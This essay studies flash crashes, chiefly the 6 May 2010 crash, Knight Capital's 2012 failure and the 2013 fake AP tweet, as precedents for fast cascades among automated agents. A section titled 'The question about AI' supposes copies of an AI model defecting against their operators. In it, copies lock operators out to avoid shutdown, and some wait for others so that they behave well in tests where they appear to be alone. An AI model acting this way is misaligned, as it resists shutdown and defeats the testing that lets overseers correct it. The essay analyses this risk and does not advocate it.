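# Flash crashes as a precedent for fast cascades among automated agents

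## What a flash crash is, and what it is being compared with

A flash crash is a deep fall in a market price that happens within minutes or seconds and mostly reverses soon after. A quick fall that lasts, such as a 20 percent drop in a company's shares after it reports terrible earnings, is not a flash crash. In a typical flash crash, automated trading programs react to prices and to one another faster than any person can follow, and the worst is over before people have worked out what is happening. The best-known case is the crash of 6 May 2010 in the United States.

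People who write about the risks of advanced AI cite flash crashes as a precedent. In these episodes, many automated systems, each doing something sensible enough on its own, moved together before anyone could step in, and AI systems might do the same. But the worry about AI is often that systems would deliberately turn against the people they work for, and that others would join them. Whether the precedent also applies to that worry depends on how a flash crash works, which starts with how an exchange matches buyers and sellers.

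### How one sale moves a price

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. A limit order joins this list at a price the trader names and trades only if someone on the other side accepts. The trader can cancel it until it trades. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available in the book. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The spread is tiny for a heavily traded share. A snapshot of Microsoft's order book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) has a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a spread of 0.7 cents.

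Now take an invented share with few offers waiting. The lowest offer to sell stands at $10.01, and the offers to buy are these:

| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 |
| $9.99 | 400 |
| $9.98 | 300 |
| $9.90 | 500 |
| $9.70 | 600 |
| $9.20 | 1,000 |

Someone sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares. The exchange matches it with buy orders from the top of the list down: 300 shares at $10.00, 400 at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and the last 200 at $9.90. The seller gets an average of $9.975 a share, a small loss. But the latest price is now $9.90, 1 percent lower, and the spread has widened from one cent to eleven. The price fell because the order was for more shares than the buyers near the top of the list wanted, not because anyone learned something new about the company.

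Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. Limit orders supply it and market orders use it up. The spread is a common indicator of liquidity, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes, but a rough one, because it depends only on the two best prices. In the invented book, the one-cent spread did not reflect the gap between $9.90 and $9.70.

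Much of the liquidity in a modern market comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker in the invented share would buy at $10.00, sell at $10.01 and keep the cent. It doesn't particularly want to own the share, and it risks holding a lot of stock while the price drops. Many market makers are also high-frequency traders, which are automated, make very many trades, hold each position briefly and end the day with almost none. Such a trader can briefly absorb a large sale, but it then has to sell the shares to somebody else.

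Market makers can also withdraw their offers. Suppose the offers to buy at $9.99 and $9.98 came from programs that cancel as soon as the price starts to slip. The same order for 1,200 shares then takes 300 at $10.00, 500 at $9.90 and 400 at $9.70, and the price falls 3 percent instead of 1. Cancelling is reasonable for each program, since a sudden large sale may mean that the seller knows something the buyers don't. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote in their *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that automated trading has improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but that studies suggest some types of it may make periods of stress worse.

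### Why falling prices bring more selling

In financial markets, a lower price attracts buyers, as it does in most shops, but it also leads some traders to sell, some of them automatically.

The simplest mechanism is the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, called the stop price. Investors use it to limit a loss, but it does not guarantee them that price. The SEC's investor bulletin *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders*, updated in August 2026, explains that the stop price is only a trigger. Once the market reaches it, the instruction becomes a market order, which may trade far from the stop price if few offers to buy are waiting.

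In the earlier example of the invented share, the price just after the first sale is $9.90, with all the original offers in place and buyers still wanting 300 shares at that price. One owner has a stop-loss order on 500 shares at $9.95. The order triggers and sells 300 shares at $9.90 and 200 at $9.70. The new price of $9.70 triggers a second owner's order, on 600 shares with a stop at $9.75, which sells 400 shares at $9.70 and 200 at $9.20. The price has now fallen 8 percent. The original sale caused ten cents of the drop, and the two stop-loss orders, which their owners had placed for protection, caused the other seventy. The second owner receives an average of about $9.53 a share, well below the $9.75 stop.

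On an ordinary day, either owner could have sold 500 or 600 shares at close to $10, but they could not both do so right after someone else had sold 1,200. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the October 1987 crash for President Reagan, called this an "illusion of liquidity" because investors had adopted strategies that relied on selling quickly, although there was never enough liquidity for all of them to sell at once.

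Borrowing has a similar effect. An investor who buys shares on credit has to keep collateral, known as margin, with a broker. When prices fall, the broker may ask for more margin or sell the investor's holdings. Other traders who expect this rationally sell first, which pushes the price down further.

Selling also spreads from one market to another, often through futures. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Futures on a share index, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies, let investors trade the whole stock market at once. The Task Force found that investors used them because they were faster and cheaper than trading hundreds of separate shares. The price of the future normally stays close to the prices of the shares, because traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When heavy selling pushes down the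 price of futures, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, so share prices fall too.

The hypothetical share is a bargain at $9.20 because nothing about the company has changed. Buyers who were absent a moment ago post new bids, and once the automatic selling ends, the price can rise nearly as fast as it fell. Anyone who sold at the bottom keeps the loss unless the exchange cancels the trade.

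### Cascades and common responses

Crowds can behave the same way for different reasons. One is a cascade, a chain in which one agent's action, or its visible effect, causes the next agent to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) mentions sitting through a boring lecture, unable to leave because not enough others have left yet. Eventually one person gets up. A few people who were eager to go follow, which makes it easier for the next few, and the hall empties.

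Now suppose a fire alarm rings in the same hall. Everyone leaves at about the same time, and each person would have left even if alone. This is a common response, in which many agents act alike because they receive the same signal or run the same program, without reacting to one another. We can tell the two cases apart by asking what would happen if the people in the hall could not see each other. In the dark, the lecturer would probably keep most of the audience, but the alarm would still empty the room.

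The distinction is harder to apply in markets because the price is a signal that all traders can see, like the alarm, but their own sales also move it. When one trader's sale lowers the price enough to trigger another's stop-loss order, the result is a cascade, even though the order reacts only to the price and neither seller needs to know that the other exists. If a news headline makes a hundred programs sell in the same second, the first wave of sales is a common response. If that wave lowers the price enough to trigger stop-loss orders, a cascade follows. Most real episodes probably contain some of each, and measuring how much requires detailed trading records.

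The crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6 percent in a day, is an earlier and slower example. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model works out how much to hold in shares at each price level, and so how much to sell as prices fall. These institutions ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, according to Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007). The Task Force concluded that an initial decline set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by these institutions and others, and that further selling then fed it. The acting head of the US futures regulator rejected this cascade theory, saying that the trading records did not fit it. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed market participants soon afterwards, and many told him that they had reacted more to prices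 than to any particular news, which does look like a cascade, though one that ran partly through people's decisions.

### The question about AI

A trading program that sells into a falling market is doing the job its owner gave it. Even when a bug makes it do something ruinous, it has no aims of its own. Deliberate defection, by contrast, is an AI system's choice to act against the people it works for in pursuit of its own aims. Locking its operators out of their computers so that they cannot shut it down would be defection, but deleting their files by mistake or attacking a stranger because its user told it to would not.

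If some AI systems turned against people in this way, could others follow faster than people could react?

AI agents could defect together through either a common response or a cascade, and what people could do about it would depend on which. Suppose ten thousand copies of one AI model work in different companies, and all of them learn that their developer is about to replace them. If each copy defects independently, that is a common response, and cutting the connections between the copies after the news has arrived achieves nothing. If most copies wait until they see that others have acted, it is a cascade, and people would want to cut those connections, or at least slow them down. Developers might catch a copy that defects independently by showing the news to it alone, but a copy that waits for others could behave perfectly in any test where it appeared to be alone.

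The threshold model is one of two standard accounts in social science of how one agent's action can lead another to act. In Granovetter's version, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A rioter in a big crowd, for instance, is less likely to be arrested than one in a small crowd. Because thresholds vary from person to person, two groups with similar average preferences may behave very differently.

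An informational cascade works through beliefs instead. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines it as a situation in which people who have seen others' choices do best to copy them, regardless of their own information. Once this starts, further choices add no information, so a long line of people can all be wrong, and a little new public evidence may make them switch.

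The threshold model fits an AI system that already wants to defect and is waiting until enough others have defected to make it safe. The informational cascade fits a system that is unsure whether to defect and treats other systems' choices as evidence. A stop-loss order is closer to the threshold model, but its threshold is a price its owner chose. If an AI system had a threshold for defecting, nobody would have chosen it, and its developers might not know what it was.

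## The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 as investors worried about government debt in Europe. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, the S&P 500 was 1.8 percent below the previous day's close, according to initial data from the SEC (2010), and by 2:40 it was 4.4 percent below. Within the next seven minutes the loss reached 8.6 percent. By 3:00 it had shrunk to 4.9 percent, and the index ended the day down a little over 3 percent, so closing prices alone do not show how unusual the day was.

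Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, spent almost five months investigating the crash. They published their account as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), though the commissions themselves took no view on it. Most later work starts from this report, including work that disagrees with it.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

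The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. The smallest possible price change, called a tick, is a quarter of an index point.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large shareholdings against a further fall. According to the staff's description, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or to how long the sale would take. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

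For roughly ten minutes, buyers absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, and so did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs bought others while selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This moved part of the selling to the stock market.

By then the high-frequency traders had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the staff's findings. They do not keep holdings like that for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, taking whatever price buyers were offering instead of waiting for a better one. They were now competing with the fund for buyers.

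The E-mini lost 5.1 percent between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28, nearly all of it in the last three and a half minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate study that uses order-book records accurate to the millisecond, puts the loss in those final minutes at almost 5 percent.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all E-mini trading, yet their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. The whole market was trading nearly 4,000 contracts a second, about 40 times the average rate of the previous three days. Despite this volume, buyers at 2:45:28 were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

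Terrence Duffy, the executive chairman of the CME's parent company, described the last second to a congressional subcommittee five days later in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). By his account, the price was just under 1,070 when several firms' sales took it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop-loss order on 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,058.25. Another stop-loss order on 150 contracts, triggered at 1,059, took it to 1,056. The price had dropped 12.75 points, or 1.2 percent, in about 500 milliseconds, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The CME's chief executive later said in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) that the last six points of the drop took five milliseconds.

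Those five milliseconds are the clearest cascade in the episode, because we know which order set off which. But they account for only about a tenth of the E-mini's fall since 2:32. The rest of the fall took longer and involved far more traders, and most of the disagreement about causes is over that part.

### How the five-second pause worked

At 2:45:28 the CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The CFTC described this safeguard, called Stop Logic, as protection against "the domino effect of one stop order triggering others". When the market reaches a stop price, the system checks the price at which the resulting sale would trade. If that price is outside a set range, six index points in either direction for the E-mini at the time, the system suspends trading before the sale goes through.

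During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel limit orders, but the exchange did not match them and accepted no new market orders. It then restarted trading with the same kind of auction it uses each morning, which sets a single opening price from all the accumulated orders.

A pause in trading helps when the order book is thin, as it had become that day. In continuous trading, a seller can deal only with the buyers present at that millisecond, even if many more would arrive a second later. A pause lets bids accumulate, so sellers have several seconds' worth of buyers when trading resumes. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but not for a person who has to find out what is going on and decide what to do.

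The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, three ticks above its low. It rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes and 6.4 percent in 23 minutes. By 3:08 it was close to its 2:32 level.

CME officials credited the pause with helping the recovery, though they had an obvious interest in showing that their exchange had worked well. Duffy himself testified that buyers from several firms had absorbed the last stop-loss sales at 1,056, at which point the price began to rise from its low. Some buying had therefore returned at almost the same moment the pause began, which makes it hard to know whether the pause ended the crash. It must have been useful that for five seconds no stop-loss order could set off another, but we can't tell from a single episode how far the price would have fallen otherwise.

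The crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. US exchanges had introduced such halts after the 1987 crash, and since 1998 the triggers had been falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow Jones index. The Dow's loss on 6 May stayed just under 10 percent, and by that time of day only a 20 percent fall would have stopped the market. Exchanges introduced halts for individual shares after the 2010 crash.

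### Why individual shares kept falling

The CME could pause trading in futures but not in shares, and some shares kept falling after futures began to recover. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, almost two minutes after the E-mini's low. The consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:47:54, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50.

Donohue blamed the stock exchanges' inconsistent rules. A US share trades on many exchanges at once, and the New York Stock Exchange had its own brake, which slowed trading in a share whose price was moving too fast. It applied this brake to Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and to Accenture at 2:46:10. The other exchanges had no matching rule, so orders went to them instead, where Donohue thought fewer buyers were waiting.

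That fits the times for those two companies but not for 3M, his other example, whose price hit bottom at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the New York exchange slowed its trading. So uncoordinated brakes on trading probably made some shares fall further, but they can't be the whole explanation.

Stop-loss orders also contributed to the crash. The staff found that falling share prices had triggered many such orders from small investors, and that there were few buyers for them. With ordinary offers gone, some orders traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that market makers posted at absurd prices, such as one cent or $100,000, without expecting anyone to accept them. Some buy orders also traded against stub quotes, and Apple's shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 each.

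Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. These were roughly 0.3 percent of all trades in those 20 minutes, which totaled about 7.1 million in the SEC's initial data. Most shares moved more or less with the index.

### Selling in proportion to volume

Selling in proportion to volume makes sense on most days, because a large sale is less noticeable when other people are trading a lot. On 6 May, however, part of the volume came from traders passing on contracts that the program itself had sold. When volume rose, the program sent more sell orders, as CNNMoney reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

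High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined position. At a selling rate of 9 percent of trading volume, those trades alone required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts over the following minute. All the buyers in the order book together were offering to take fewer than 1,050.

A little algebra gives an idea of how strong this feedback could become. Let *B* be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program, and *V* the total with it. The program sells 0.09*V*. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to *k* contracts of trading, counting the program's own sale and every time someone passes the contract on. Then

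*V* = *B* + 0.09*kV*, so *V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09*k*).

| Trades per contract sold (*k*) | Total volume as a multiple of *B* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 100 |

Volume barely responds when each contract changes hands only once or twice, but the effect increases steeply as contracts change hands more often. Above *k* = 11.1, volume has no stable level.

A minute-by-minute example with *B* at 10,000 contracts shows why. With *k* = 5, volume rises from 10,000 to 14,500 to 16,525, and levels off at about 18,200. With *k* = 12, it rises from 10,000 to 20,800 to 32,464 to 45,061, and keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell or something else in the market fails.

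Each contract traded leads to 0.09*k* more. This number is a branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. A disturbance eventually dies out if the ratio is below 1 and tends to grow if it is above 1.

We don't know the real value of *k*. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. If the feedback had produced all of that increase, *k* would have been about 9.7 and the branching ratio about 0.88. But many other investors were trading for their own reasons, so the average *k* was probably lower. *k* surely varied too, since contracts changed hands much faster towards the end.

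The feedback was also slow. The program set its rate from the previous minute's volume, so it could build up selling pressure over several minutes but could not respond to anything that happened within half a second. This feedback therefore did not drive the final plunge.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people immediately blamed high-frequency traders. To check, Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini trades from 6 May and the three days before it, using the CFTC's confidential audit trail. For every trade, the audit trail records the accounts on both sides, the time to the second, and which order had been waiting in the book.

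The researchers sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May by behaviour. Over the three previous days, 195 of them had bought and sold a lot but never held much relative to their trading. The researchers called the 16 most active of these high-frequency traders and the other 179 market makers. They classed accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold over a day as fundamental buyers or sellers, assuming that these accounts wanted to change what they owned. Apart from the very small accounts, the rest were "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

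The 16 accounts made up 29 percent of the day's volume. Their combined position rarely went beyond 4,000 contracts in either direction, on 6 May or the earlier days. The researchers wrote that a reader could not pick out the day of the crash from a chart of these traders' holdings if the dates and prices were removed.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000 of these, and opportunistic traders absorbed most of the remaining 34,000. High-frequency traders did not start this selling, but they were not willing to hold enough contracts to offset it.

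Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading as they did every day. Suppose that the best offers to buy, at 1,000.00, total only 100 contracts. A fast trader that sees they are about to run out sells 100 contracts to those buyers before anyone else can, then offers to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, it buys the contracts back one tick lower and makes $1,250.

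In a calm market this does little more than bring the price change forward by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner. Slower market makers keep buying contracts just before the price drops, so they have more reason to withdraw. When they do, fewer orders are left in the book for the next round.

The trading records support this description of their behaviour. On the three earlier days, the 16 accounts made 34 percent of all aggressive sales but 55 percent of those in the last 100 contracts before the price moved down. On 6 May the figures were 26 and 39 percent. The pattern was weaker that day partly because opportunistic traders were also selling more aggressively just before the price fell.

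It is harder to establish whether high-frequency trading deepened the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is more cautious in the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016. Its main finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, and its conclusion leaves out the claim that they made things worse. The researchers still noted that these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, at the same time as further large price falls. But prices and holdings influence each other from one second to the next, and the researchers said they were not drawing causal conclusions from the link between them.

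I would also be cautious about the "did not change" result. It comes from a statistical test on about 800 seconds of very noisy data, and such a test can easily miss a change that lasted only for the last 15 seconds. The audit trail also contains only completed trades, not cancelled offers, so we can't tell from the study how much these traders worsened the crash by withdrawing.

The finding that the 16 accounts behaved normally is uncomfortable, because a supervisor watching each one for odd behaviour would probably have found little to report during most of the fall. Behaviour that was harmless on Wednesday may have done harm on Thursday because the market around it was different.

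### The dispute over causes

The CFTC and SEC staff attribute the crash to a large seller in a thin market, and I think this explanation has the best support. Fundamental buyers failed to absorb 34,000 contracts, close to the 35,000 that the Waddell & Reed program had sold by 2:45. If everyone else had acted the same, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced without those sales. Aldrich and colleagues also found this account consistent with their order-book data, and they built a simulation in which a large sale, combined with the conditions of that afternoon, can produce a flash crash without any news. Kirilenko and colleagues agree with the staff, but this adds less support than it seems to, because the staff based their account partly on an early version of the Kirilenko study.

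Waddell & Reed disagreed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off, that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, and that the price had risen during its trade. The last point is true of the later part of the sale, because the program had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the price hit bottom and sold the rest as the price rose. Its 75,000 contracts were also only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day.

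Other sellers were also selling heavily. Excluding the program's 35,000 contracts, fundamental sellers sold about 59,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, seven times what the whole group normally sold in the same period. During the recovery, fundamental sellers sold even more than they had during the decline, but the price rose because enough buyers had entered the market.

The sale probably started the fall, but its size alone does not explain how far prices fell. That depended on whether other traders stayed in the market, left it or joined the selling. On this account, the agents' reactions to one another amplified the crash.

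Market makers lose money when they fill orders from better-informed traders, and economists call such orders toxic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara estimated toxicity from how one-sided the trading was and found abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. Those losses may have led many market makers to withdraw their offers before the large sale arrived.

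This would mean that market makers withdrew largely because the same orders were hurting all of them, not because the others were withdrawing. That helps explain why the market was fragile that afternoon, but a condition that lasted for hours can't explain why prices collapsed at 2:42. One-sided trading also isn't necessarily informed trading. Waddell & Reed was selling to reduce its risk, and as far as anyone knows it had no secret information.

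Menkveld and Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and compared E-mini and SPY prices every 25 milliseconds. They found price gaps between the two that offered large profits, both before and after the pause. Arbitrageurs would normally have closed such gaps. If they had stopped, the futures market lost some of its most important buyers just when they were needed.

Not all arbitrageurs can have left, since opportunistic traders bought about 31,000 more contracts than they sold during the fall, probably in large part for arbitrage. Donohue said that the E-mini and SPY moved "virtually in tandem" until the pause. The link between them could still have broken, because a slower chart doesn't show gaps that last a fraction of a second. A more serious difficulty with treating the broken link as the cause of the crash is that arbitrageurs may have pulled back because prices were already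 moving too fast for them to rely on completing both halves of a trade. In that case, the link broke as part of a cascade that was already under way.

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini. His method was spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. On 6 May his software kept about $200 million of sell orders in the book, a few steps above the market price, and moved them whenever the price moved so that nobody could accept them. Other traders would see what looked like many people waiting to sell and might expect the price to fall. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish what effect his orders had.

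Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect directly. They found that sell orders well away from the market price had built up in the hour before the crash, as expected from Sarao's trading. But they also found that, on a range of days, imbalances that far from the market barely predicted later prices. Experts working for the government had reached the opposite conclusion. Sarao had been trading this way since 2009 without causing a crash, however, which makes it hard to believe that his orders alone were enough to cause this one.

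Navinder Sarao's spoof orders can't be ruled out as a contributing cause. If some programs looked for signals deep in the order book, his orders could have led them to sell or leave the market. The crash would then have depended on automated agents reacting to false signals of other traders' intentions. Nobody has shown that any program reacted to his orders in this way.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that, from about the time the crash began, reports of some SPY trades reached the public price feed later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the late reports to carry a label, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards.

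Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they were receiving made no sense, and returned once they knew which ones to ignore, which would be a common response to bad data. Or the trading may have been so fast that some firms fell behind with their reports, and the delay was a symptom of that speed. The researchers called the idea "preliminary and tenuous". The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so the timing of the recovery fits either explanation, or both.

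Heavy automated trading in a nervous market was not enough to produce a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when traders sent the CME more electronic messages than on any previous day. The market was under similar stress that day, and the E-mini's price followed a similar path for most of the same afternoon hour, but there was no flash crash.

Outside researchers do not have the code that would show what the programs active on 6 May were designed to do when prices fell or data arrived late. No one can rerun the afternoon with the large seller, Sarao or the stop-loss orders removed.

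## A faulty program, a false headline and a move without a trigger, 2012 to 2014

Three later episodes lacked most of the complications of the 6 May 2010 crash. In August 2012 one firm's software malfunctioned. In April 2013 many traders saw the same false news at once. In October 2014 the price of US government debt rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes, and investigators with access to the trading records could not determine what started it.

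### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the fullest official account of Knight's failure on 1 August 2012. It is a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

One of Knight's systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For example, it might send an order for 1,000 shares as ten orders for 100 each. A program like this has to count the shares it has traded and stop at 1,000.

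The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change meant that Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete, but nothing activated it for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code, written to replace Power Peg, reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. On any server without the new code, setting the flag to "yes" would still start Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that needed it. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the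 mistake.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 19,000 per order and nearly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but Knight had not set it up to pass this to the router.

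By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### The warnings and the attempted fix

Knight had some warning that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for trading before the market opened at 9:30, triggered the emails because of the same botched installation. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The word "disabled" didn't suggest an emergency, and to understand the message, a reader would have had to know that Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

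Senior staff noticed a problem when the market opened. Knight's systems put trades they could not match to a customer's order into a holding account, which was filling up fast. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The screen staff used to watch the firm's positions did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which one was causing the buildup.

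Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a sensible first guess when software breaks after a change. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and those seven servers also still held the old code, so they started doing what the eighth was doing. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of this step, so we can't tell how much of the loss it caused.

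In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of trading and contributed to price changes of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price changed by more than 10 percent. Because of these trades, some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse ones.

Knight's failure was not a cascade, because the damage did not depend on anyone else joining in. Some programs may well have chased the price changes (the SEC did not examine whether they did), but Knight's router would have sent much the same orders without them. Knight was also buying some shares while selling others, so there was no general fall for other traders to join. The fault did spread from one server to others inside the firm, but Knight's own staff spread it. Several servers then malfunctioned because they were running the same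 code, which is a common response on a very small scale.

The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. The router also had no safeguard that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not look more broadly at whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

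### The hacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 at 1:07 p.m. to as low as 1,563.03 by 1:10, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). The drop was just under 1 percent, worth $136 billion, and the index recovered within three minutes.

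The account had nearly two million followers, and Twitter users shared the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* adds that the report never appeared on AP's news wire, where other media would have expected to find it. AP announced within minutes that someone had hacked its account.

Some programs at the time could have read the tweet. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) explains that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were already selling news in a form that trading programs could use. The two companies tagged individual words in an article and scored each one for how good or bad it sounded, and a program could add up the scores and trade on the total. A sentence containing "White House", "explosions" and "injured" would presumably have scored very badly, whether or not it was true. Since 2009 the company Streambase had also let its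 clients feed tweets into their trading programs. A Harvard professor estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were considering whether to use sources such as news articles.

But that doesn't show what these programs did on the day. Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the tweet went out at 1:07:50 and the first high-frequency traders reacted about 15 seconds later. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, and most of those that use news look only for specific items, such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader concluded that people had probably sold first and that programs following the price then joined in.

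Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading put more of the blame on computers. He told Zarroli, in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets Drop*, that high-speed programs were almost certainly why the market fell so fast, and noted that computers could now read news. The two views are partly compatible, since people could have started the selling and programs could have sped it up. They differ over whether programs that had read the tweet did an important part of the selling.

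The 15-second delay is some evidence for Hunsader's view, because a person can easily read one sentence and press a button in that time, and a program would normally need far less. However, a program that waited until many people had shared a tweet could take just as long. The figure is also one analyst's estimate that depends on him correctly identifying which trades came from high-frequency firms. No official study of who sold first, like the 2010 study of the E-mini, supports either side.

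### How much was a reaction to the falling price?

People who sold because of the tweet were responding to a shared trigger, while programs that sold because the price was falling were part of a cascade.

Hunsader suggested an explanation in between, that some programs may have processed the bad news without selling on it, but were then set to sell sooner than usual once the price began to fall. In the threshold model, the news would have lowered their thresholds.

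An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Nine programs each sell once when the price has fallen by a set amount, the first at 0.2 percent, the second at 0.3 percent, and so on up to 1 percent. Each program's sale would lower the price by 0.1 percent. People read a headline and sell enough to lower the price by 0.1 percent. That is not enough to trigger any of the programs, so the fall stops there.

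Now suppose that the headline also halves every threshold, so that they run from 0.1 to 0.5 percent:

| Fall in price so far | Programs that now sell | New total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.8% | 2 | 1.0% |

People sell the same amount in both cases, but the price falls ten times as far with the cascade. The cascade would not have happened without the headline, so it would be misleading to attribute a tenth of this fall to the headline and nine tenths to the cascade.

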